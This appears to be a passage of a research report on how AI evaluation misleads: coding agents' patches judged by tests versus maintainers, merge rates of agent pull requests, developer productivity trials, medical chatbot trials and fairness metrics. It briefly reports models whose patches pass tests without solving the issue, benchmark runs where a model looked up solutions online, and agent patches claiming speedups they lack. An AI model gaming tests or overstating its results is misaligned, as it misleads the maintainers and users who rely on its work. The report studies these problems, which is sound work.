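The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw rate of 34% would mean 41% of the model's patches were good, not 50%. Some of the rejected human patches may also have had real faults by today's standards, since a project's conventions can change after a merge. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a merge on average, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches. When METR counted any patch rated above 80%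 as a success, the models still scored about half as well as they did on the tests.

Having two maintainers review the same patch and correcting their agreement for chance would measure noise more directly, but METR's two scikit-learn reviewers each reviewed different patches. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the large gap for pytest could be due to a strict project or a strict reviewer.

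Forecasts depend heavily on whether tests or maintainers judge the code. METR estimated the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that each model could complete half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when judged by tests and 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. Acceptance by maintainers also seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, which would mean that the benchmark overstates progress more each year. That result is fragile, because its standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. The trend was also in the opposite direction for scikit-learn.

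### Faults that better tests could catch

METR's reasons for rejection include two different kinds of failure. If a patch does not solve the issue or breaks other code, someone could in principle write a test to catch it. Such failures reflect gaps in the metrics, and they were common. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed in its report on the study that many rejections resulted from basic functional errors and not just style.

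The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the issue. Opus 4 produced many more patches whose only fault was poor quality, in cases where 3.7 Sonnet would have failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in quality, and GPT-5's quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models.

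In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched code from 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks to measure how many the benchmark's tests would miss. The tests caught 77% of them. Tests that the coding agents had written alongside their own patches caught 23% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, but the benchmark discards the agents' tests before grading.

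Adding tests catches some of these patches, but not all. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes using language models to find inputs on which passing patches failed and turn them into new tests for a set of training tasks. The new tests rejected 264 of 484 wrongly passed patches. To avoid rejecting correct solutions, the researchers kept a test only if the developers' fix and every other patch not known to be wrong still passed it. They could add no tests for 81 tasks, mostly because the developers' fix was the only patch they could trust, and a test that only one solution passes may reject other correct solutions.

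Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken, some because the tests demand details that the task never mentions. For engineers who reviewed the suspect tasks, the most common problem was tests that checked too little, which they found in 9.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found this problem in 4.1%. The company had earlier concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal about models' software skills.

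### Faults that depend on a project's standards

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be code that the maintainers don't want. Reviewers often complain that models change more than they need to. Goel and colleagues tested this complaint on 6,728 successful patches from 18 models, many of them from 2026, and found that patch size was a misleading measure of waste. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. When the researchers removed each block of code in turn and reran the tests, they found that an average of 11% of the blocks in a model's patch were unnecessary, compared with 14% in the developers' own patches.

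This more careful measure still depends on the tests. When Goel and colleagues also checked whether removing a block moved the program's behaviour away from the developer's fix, the models did slightly worse than the developers. Across models, the share of necessary code was almost unrelated to the share of tasks solved.

Other standards have no obvious measure until a maintainer states them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to send all warnings through one new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the same output. Users would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old output. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the patch.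 Once someone has decided that this difference matters, a check that reads the code can detect it, though no test of the program's current output can.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, turns many such decisions into automatic checks. Maintainers wrote the criteria for tasks from their own projects and marked some as "blockers", meaning that failing any one of them would stop a merge. Tests, scripts and model judges then grade each patch, so the benchmark predicts maintainers' decisions without asking them to review each one. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. A later version of the benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, also gives zero to runs in which the model looked up solutions on the internet.

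Lu and colleagues' work is the closest to a repeat of METR's study with 2026 models, but the scores are not comparable. The maintainers chose hard tasks, and Lu and colleagues give no acceptance rate for ordinary human patches, so it is hard to tell what a good score is. Stronger models have also come out since. Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blind review, and its figures may well be too pessimistic for current models. METR thought better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

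### What merge rates reveal

Coding agents now submit huge numbers of pull requests to real projects, but projects merge and reject changes for many reasons and often don't record the reasons. Counting how many pull requests get merged is therefore a poor substitute for a dedicated study.

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests from five agents. Only 35.7% of the rejections showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had causes such as duplicate work or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Of the merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or the reviewer's own edits, so a merge did not always mean that the agent's original work was acceptable.

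Their counts show how misleading comparisons of agents can be. The table combines merge rates from their full set of 9,799 pull requests with reasons from the sample they read.

| Estimated share of all the agent's pull requests | Devin | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54% | 71% |
| Rejected after a clear failure by the agent | 11% | 14% |
| Rejected for workflow reasons | 21% | 5% |
| Rejected with no visible reason | 14% | 10% |

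Codex has a much higher merge rate than Devin, but its rate of clear failure is no lower. The three-point difference in failure rates is within sampling error. Most of the gap in merge rates comes from workflow. The two agents also worked on different tasks in different projects.

Another reason a merge is weak evidence of human judgement is that nobody may have looked closely at the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. AI tools alone had reviewed 59% of the rest, so a person reviewed only about 16% of the total. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones, so projects aren't necessarily more careless with agents. However, about a quarter of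 the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human work.

A program can sometimes check what a reviewer did not. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 patches in which an agent tried to make software run faster. They reran 30 merged patches and found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Reading the code is a poor way to judge such a patch, because speed is hard to see in code but easy for a machine to measure. Acceptance depended heavily on how many of the agents' other pull requests a project had merged, rising from 33% in projects that had merged few to 84% in those that had merged most.

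### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Maintainers in METR's study judged code, whereas people surveyed about AI tools usually report how much the tools help them. An earlier METR experiment gives reason to distrust such reports.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

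The developers also reported how long they had spent on each task, but their error was in the comparison. Nobody did the same task twice, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way, whereas a maintainer can judge a patch by looking at it. Random disagreement among maintainers averages out over many patches, and a human baseline can correct for general strictness. The developers tended to err in the same direction, so asking more of them would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

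The slowdown applies to developers using early-2025 tools on large projects that they knew well and that had high standards. METR has since suggested that its maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If many patches that pass their tests are not ready to merge, someone has to spend time fixing them.

A second trial, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks, began in August 2025 and ran into a different problem. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among the ten developers who had returned from the original trial and 4% less among the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. When METR published these figures in February 2026, it called them an unreliable signal and probably an underestimate of the benefit. Some developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those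 who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR learned this by asking developers, since the task times could not include tasks that were never submitted. Developers could say which tasks they had left out, even though people can be poor judges of how much faster AI makes them.

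One way around the problem is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task and measures the benefit of using a better model, not the benefit of using AI at all.

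METR still runs surveys because they are cheap and can cover many kinds of work. In one survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers could be sincere, since AI may help someone quickly build a dashboard that they would never have bothered to build before. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

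Measures of a developer's speed, even accurate ones, also leave out the time someone else spends reviewing the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding agents made developers more productive, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often, so the firms' software output rose less than their coding productivity.

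## Medical chatbots that know the answer but do not help the patient find it

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually can't test the answer the way a programmer can run AI-written code to see whether it works, and must decide what to do before anyone knows the diagnosis. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

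Developers often check a chatbot's medical knowledge with exam questions, and leading models pass easily. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people can use that knowledge. They measured what participants got right, so their main findings do not depend on anyone's opinion of the chatbots.

### How the Oxford trial worked

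Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. A condition counted as relevant if any of the four listed it.

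Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and asked each to play the patient in up to two scenarios. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and told a control group to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

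Participants then chose one of the five courses of action and named every condition they considered relevant. The course of action was correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. The conditions were scored as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list, allowing for misspellings. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so this rule gave them few extra chances to be right. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

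### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
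| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when working alone and about 69% when talking to a participant, while participants included one in fewer than 35% of their final answers. So about 26 cases in 100 were lost because the chatbot didn't name a relevant condition during the conversation, and at least 34 because the participant didn't include one in the final answer after the chatbot had named it. Participants may have taken even less from the chatbot than these figures suggest, since some may have thought of the right condition themselves.

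The control group did better at naming conditions. Its odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models could help less with this choice, since even alone they were right only 56% of the time on average.

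To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these conversations. One person playing a patient with gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

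The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Two others focused on an incidental term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In a single conversation, one chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two people asked GPT-4o about the same bleed on the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that a stiff neck is also a sign of something very serious, so both messages warranted alarm, or at least a question about how the headache had started. The missing detail alone may not explain the difference in advice,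 since a model's answers to the same message can vary by chance.

When the chatbot did name a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it.

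### How participants rated the chatbots

After the task, participants reported how confident they were and whether they would recommend chatbots to family and friends. They tended to be more confident about how urgent the case was when they had judged it correctly.

Comparisons between groups were more misleading. Users of all three chatbots had done worse than the control group at naming conditions. Yet GPT-4o users were about as confident as the control group and significantly more likely to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, while Llama 3 and Command R+ users were about as willing as the control group to recommend them. The only rating that reflected the worse performance was the confidence of Command R+ users, which was lower than the control group's.

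Most of the control group had not used a chatbot right before answering, so part of the GPT-4o group's enthusiasm may reflect a pleasant recent experience. A company that surveyed those users would have received encouraging answers and no sign that people did better with a search engine.

### Exam questions and simulated users as substitutes

Trials like this are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two automated tests could have predicted the results. The first used 236 questions that mentioned conditions from the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. They outscored the corresponding participants in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while the participants scored below 20%.

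Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so they did not show which scenarios would cause trouble. Small numbers of questions may explain some of this. Only six questions were on tinnitus, for example, so one more right answer would raise that score by 17 points. But the exam also leaves out the main difficulty, because each question supplies the relevant facts in clear language and nobody has to act on the answer.

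The second test replaced the participants with simulated users. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms. They gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three chatbots before answering the same two questions. They ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated users did better than real people on both measures, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten runs chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

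For each chatbot, the researchers then fitted a straight line predicting real users' accuracy on each scenario from simulated users' accuracy. The slope is how many points real accuracy rises, on average, for each extra point of simulated accuracy.

| | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
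| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Suppose simulated users name a relevant condition 90% of the time in one scenario and 40% of the time in another. If the slope were 1, a developer would expect real users' scores in the two scenarios to differ by 50 points. With a slope of 0.33, the expected difference would be about 16 points. With a slope of −0.01, it would be almost zero, so the simulation would not help the developer predict in which scenario real users would do better.

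A simulator can be useful even if the slope is well below 1. If real users' scores rose and fell with the simulated ones but covered a narrower range, a developer could correct for that by rescaling the simulated scores. Rescaling can't fix a slope near zero, because the real scores then barely change with the simulated ones. But each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true slope for conditions with Command R+ could be as high as 0.5. The result is good evidence against this simulator, but weaker evidence against simulation in general.

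### More realistic simulated patients

A later paper, *The Average Patient* (2026), suggests why simulated users are so uniform. It compared simulated psychiatric patients from 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas two real people with the same total may have quite different symptoms. A short description of a patient contains little information, and the model seems to fill in the rest with whatever is typical. Larger models, reasoning and different prompts did not bring the variation up to that of real people, but supplying real symptom profiles helped.

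Other researchers make simulated patients worse at explaining themselves. When *VeriSim* (2026) did this, the score of one small medical model, BioMistral-7B, fell from 64.2% to 41.8%, and two larger models lost about 16 points each. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), physicians compared a vaguer simulated patient with a standard one in 41 dialogues. They judged the vaguer patient more realistic in 19, the standard one in 10, and the two comparable in 12. If the two were equally realistic, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

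Realism ratings like these do not answer the question that Bean and colleagues asked. A doctor who reads one transcript can judge whether a patient might plausibly talk that way, but ten plausible transcripts can still be far too alike. Doctors may also make the wrong comparison. *VERA-MH* (2026), which uses simulated users to test mental health chatbots, warns that clinicians may judge realism by comparing the conversations to talk therapy, although people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

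Training the simulated user on recorded chatbot conversations would avoid that problem, but the choice of recordings may affect both how the simulated user behaves and what researchers conclude about the chatbot, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026). Comparing simulated and real users on the same tasks, as the Oxford team did, is a better check on any of these simulators than a realism score.

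### Invented patients and 2024 models

The participants in the Oxford trial were not ill. They earned £2.25 each for reading about someone else's symptoms, and did not have the fear or pain that might make a real patient more careful or less clear. Real patients also know things that a written scenario leaves out, and can check whether a symptom is still there. The scenarios covered common conditions, and chatbots might be more useful for rare ones that people would not think to search for.

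In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the doctor who led the trial's medical side, said that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports this for the 2024 models, which are now several generations old, but cannot establish it for current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether the people using them would also do better.

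The team responds to this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. They argue that studies of newer systems for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) point to the same problems. One prominent study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), used 60 written cases. According to *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care.

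These errors are serious, but no patients took part, so the study cannot show how much useful information people miss when they talk to a newer model. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) also object that the study forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions. OpenAI similarly told Pulse Today that the test did not reflect typical use. The objection seems fair, but it applies equally to exams without patients that chatbots pass.

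### Chatbots that ask questions first

Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched their final diagnosis. A chatbot that asked how every headache began might have given both Oxford participants the same advice.

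People seem to like it when a chatbot asks them questions. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers built a chatbot that seeks out missing details. In their final study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with it and with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, without knowing which was which. They rated the one that sought details as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. The Oxford survey gives reason not to treat these opinions as a measure of accuracy.

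*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google study, did measure accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to one of five chatbots based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead, as consumer chatbots usually do, and the other four interviewed the user first. The researchers asked participants what diagnosis a healthcare provider had given them, and counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its five suggestions.

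The interviewing chatbots were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. Two covered the standard questions that medical students learn and were right in 77.5% of cases. The other two chose their own questions and were right in 72.1%, but the difference was not significant. The researchers analysed only conversations with at least ten words from the user, and they removed any that a Gemini model judged impossible to assess. These filters were probably most likely to remove conversations in which people explained themselves badly, so the accuracy figures may be too high for all five chatbots.

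Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to what participants left out or misreported, and Sayres and colleagues explain it in much the same way. The Oxford figures do not support this explanation, because more cases went wrong after the chatbot had named a relevant condition than before. Better questions from the chatbot might reduce the earlier failures. *SymptomAI* did not test for the later ones, because it scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses and not what the user concluded from it. A user given five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously and whether to see a doctor tonight.

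Supervised use in clinics may reduce that problem, because a doctor sees the result. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors supervised every conversation and never had to stop one under the preset safety rules, although they made corrections or additions in up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study that could show this.

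### What the conversation log leaves out

Better metrics could have caught part of the Oxford failure. In the transcripts, a chatbot advised a user with a stiff neck to rest in a dark room, and a program could look for such contradictions between warning signs and advice. It could also check whether the chatbot found out when a pain began, where it was and how bad it was before giving advice. A program can't supply facts the user never mentioned, but it can count how often the chatbot gave advice without asking for them.

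The rest was missing from the logs, which do not record what users decided after closing the window. Bean and colleagues could measure this loss because they asked every participant for a decision and already knew the right answers from the cases they had commissioned. A company with real users normally knows neither the user's decision nor the right answer. Even Breda and colleagues, who asked participants for a diagnosis at the time and again two weeks later, could link a diagnosis to only about 9% of them.

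A company can at least ask users what they plan to do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker that records both its advice and the care users say they intend to seek. Comparing the two could show how many people plan to stay at home after the software tells them to go to hospital, but not whether the advice was right or whether they kept to their plan.

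Developers can also reuse what the Oxford participants wrote, since Bean and colleagues have published the conversations. A new model could answer the same opening messages, and a program could check whether it names a relevant condition or asks for the missing detail. This would be more realistic than giving the model a complete scenario, but it only works for the first reply, because a participant who received a different answer would have written something different next. Researchers would have to recruit new participants to find out what people would decide after talking to the new model.

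## Decisions that meet a fairness formula and still seem unfair to people

The Oxford researchers had an answer key from doctors, but there is none for judging whether a lender, an employer or a welfare office treats people fairly. Fairness formulas compare how a system treats different groups, and a program can apply them to every decision. But the formulas conflict, and people often care about things that none of them covers. People can also miss a bias that a formula would reveal, because they usually see only their own result.

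### Two formulas and one perfect system

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that a system approves the same share of applicants in every group. Equalised odds means that its error rates are the same in every group, so a qualified applicant's chance of approval does not depend on their group, and neither does an unqualified applicant's.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. Of these, 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A perfect system approves exactly those 90 people. It meets equalised odds because it makes no errors in either group, but it breaks demographic parity because it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

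The lender could reach parity with the same number of loans by approving 45 people in each group, but it would have to turn away 15 qualified people in group A and lend to 15 unqualified people in group B. It could also hold a lottery.

| | Perfect system | 45 approvals per group, qualified people first | Lottery with a 45% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 60% and 30% | 45% and 45% | 45% and 45% |
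| Approval rate among the qualified | 100% and 100% | 75% and 100% | 45% and 45% |
| Approval rate among the unqualified | 0% and 0% | 0% and 21% | 45% and 45% |
| Demographic parity | Broken | Met | Met |
| Equalised odds | Met | Broken | Met |

Only the lottery meets both formulas, and this is no accident. Let *t* be the approval rate among qualified people and *f* the rate among unqualified people. Equalised odds makes *t* and *f* the same in both groups. For the overall approval rates to match as well,

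0.6*t* + 0.4*f* = 0.3*t* + 0.7*f*

which is true only if *t* = *f*. When groups differ in how many people are qualified, a system can therefore meet both formulas only by approving unqualified people as readily as qualified ones.

A monitor can compute demographic parity as soon as the system has made its decisions, if the records show each person's group. Equalised odds also requires knowing who was qualified, and a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Even complete records would not settle which formula to use. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that over fifty fairness metrics have been proposed and call the choice between them a value judgement. One common rule triggers a warning when a group's approval rate is less than 0.8 times that of the most favoured group. The perfect system has a ratio of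 0.5, so it would trigger the warning. Whether that is a false alarm depends on why fewer people in group B are qualified and whether the lender's test of "qualified" is fair.

### Amsterdam's choice of formula

Amsterdam had to make this choice for Smart Check, a model that picked welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published four measures of the original model, based on results the city had computed for it.

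| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but worse for Dutch applicants on the last. The city decided to equalise the share of applicants the model wrongly flagged between the two groups, because needless investigations do harm and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It reweighted the training data, which removed most of the gap in tests.

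In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce their number. Amsterdam shelved the project that November. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public description of Smart Check, still includes a claim from before the pilot's results that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

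The people whom Smart Check would have judged had objected much earlier, on different grounds. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

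Meeting the city's formula could not resolve this objection, because the formula compares the burden on different groups but doesn't measure the size of that burden. A model that wrongly flags 20% of every group meets it perfectly. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was too much emotion in the council for it ever to approve. He may be right, but the increase in investigations gave some support to the council's worry.

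### What people judge besides the outcome

Research on justice in courts and workplaces helps sort such objections. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) distinguish distributive justice (who gets what), procedural justice (whether the process is open, consistent and impartial) and interactional justice (whether people receive respect and an adequate explanation). Demographic parity is close to some ideas of distributive justice, but fairness formulas are much less useful for assessing respect, explanations or the right to contest a decision.

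People also care about which facts a system uses. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača and Gummadi, 2018), an early survey about predicting crime, identified eight properties that shape these judgements, including whether a fact is relevant, whether it is reliable and whether the person it describes had any choice about it. The researchers could predict with over 85% accuracy whether a respondent would call the use of a fact fair, based on that respondent's ratings of the fact on all eight properties. A program can make that prediction only after the respondent has supplied the ratings, and respondents disagreed considerably. A review of the field, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), cites a study in which respondents considered it more unfair to use race or political affiliation than age or health.

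People also care about how much control a system leaves its users. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), participants discussed how the lending charity Kiva should rank the loans it shows to lenders. They repeatedly brought up autonomy and warned against steering lenders' choices too much.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much weight people give to procedure. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose eight times between two invented hiring systems, and randomly varied six features of each system.

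| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision, with help from AI | 27.2 points |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
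| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

The value job seekers placed on an appeal differed by at most 3 points between a system that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified people and one that wrongly rejected 30%. If they valued an appeal only as a way to reverse mistakes, it should have mattered more to them when the system made more mistakes. They may value the chance to be heard partly for its own sake. They may also have doubted that appeals to a very inaccurate system would work, since the descriptions didn't include a success rate. All these choices were hypothetical, with no delay or effort attached to an appeal.

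The bias audit, the feature closest to a fairness formula, came last among job seekers' choices. New York City requires a bias audit for the hiring tools its law covers but does not require employers to offer applicants an alternative process. European data protection law gives people a qualified right to human intervention in certain automated decisions and to contest them. Job seekers have good reason to prefer features that could help their own case, so their choices are not an argument against audits. But those choices suggest that passing an audit will not make a hiring system much more acceptable to applicants.

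### Experiments in which people rated algorithms

Perceived fairness depends on people's judgement, but people can be wrong about whether a system is biased. One of the founding experiments shows how much their own result affects their opinion.

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They told the workers that an algorithm would decide who earned a qualification for better-paid work. Some workers saw a table in which the algorithm's error rates were nearly equal across groups, and others saw one with large gaps, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Each worker then received a pass or a fail and rated the algorithm's fairness from 1 to 7.

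A fail lowered the rating by 1.03 points and a biased error table lowered it by 0.40, or roughly two thirds and a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation of 1.5. The researchers assigned passes and fails at random, so the effect of a fail cannot reflect any difference in the algorithm.

Descriptions of how the organisation had built and used the algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. One description covered whether staff reviewed each decision, and this review mattered greatly to the job seekers in 2026. The job seekers compared two systems side by side, whereas each Mechanical Turk worker saw only one, which may explain much of the difference in results. Most real applicants also see only one system and may not notice what it lacks.

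More recent experiments have examined what people want an algorithm to do about differences between groups. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, showed 1,193 US residents a description of an algorithm that helped with either hiring or bail. The "fair" version treated similar people alike regardless of group, the "affirmative" version favoured historically marginalised groups, and the "discriminatory" version favoured privileged ones. A control group was not told how the algorithm treated different groups.

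The type of algorithm had a large effect on fairness ratings. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside the other factors, was 0.19 for hiring and 0.24 for bail. Participants rated equal treatment highest in both cases. They rated the affirmative algorithm above the discriminatory one for hiring, but rated the two about the same for bail.

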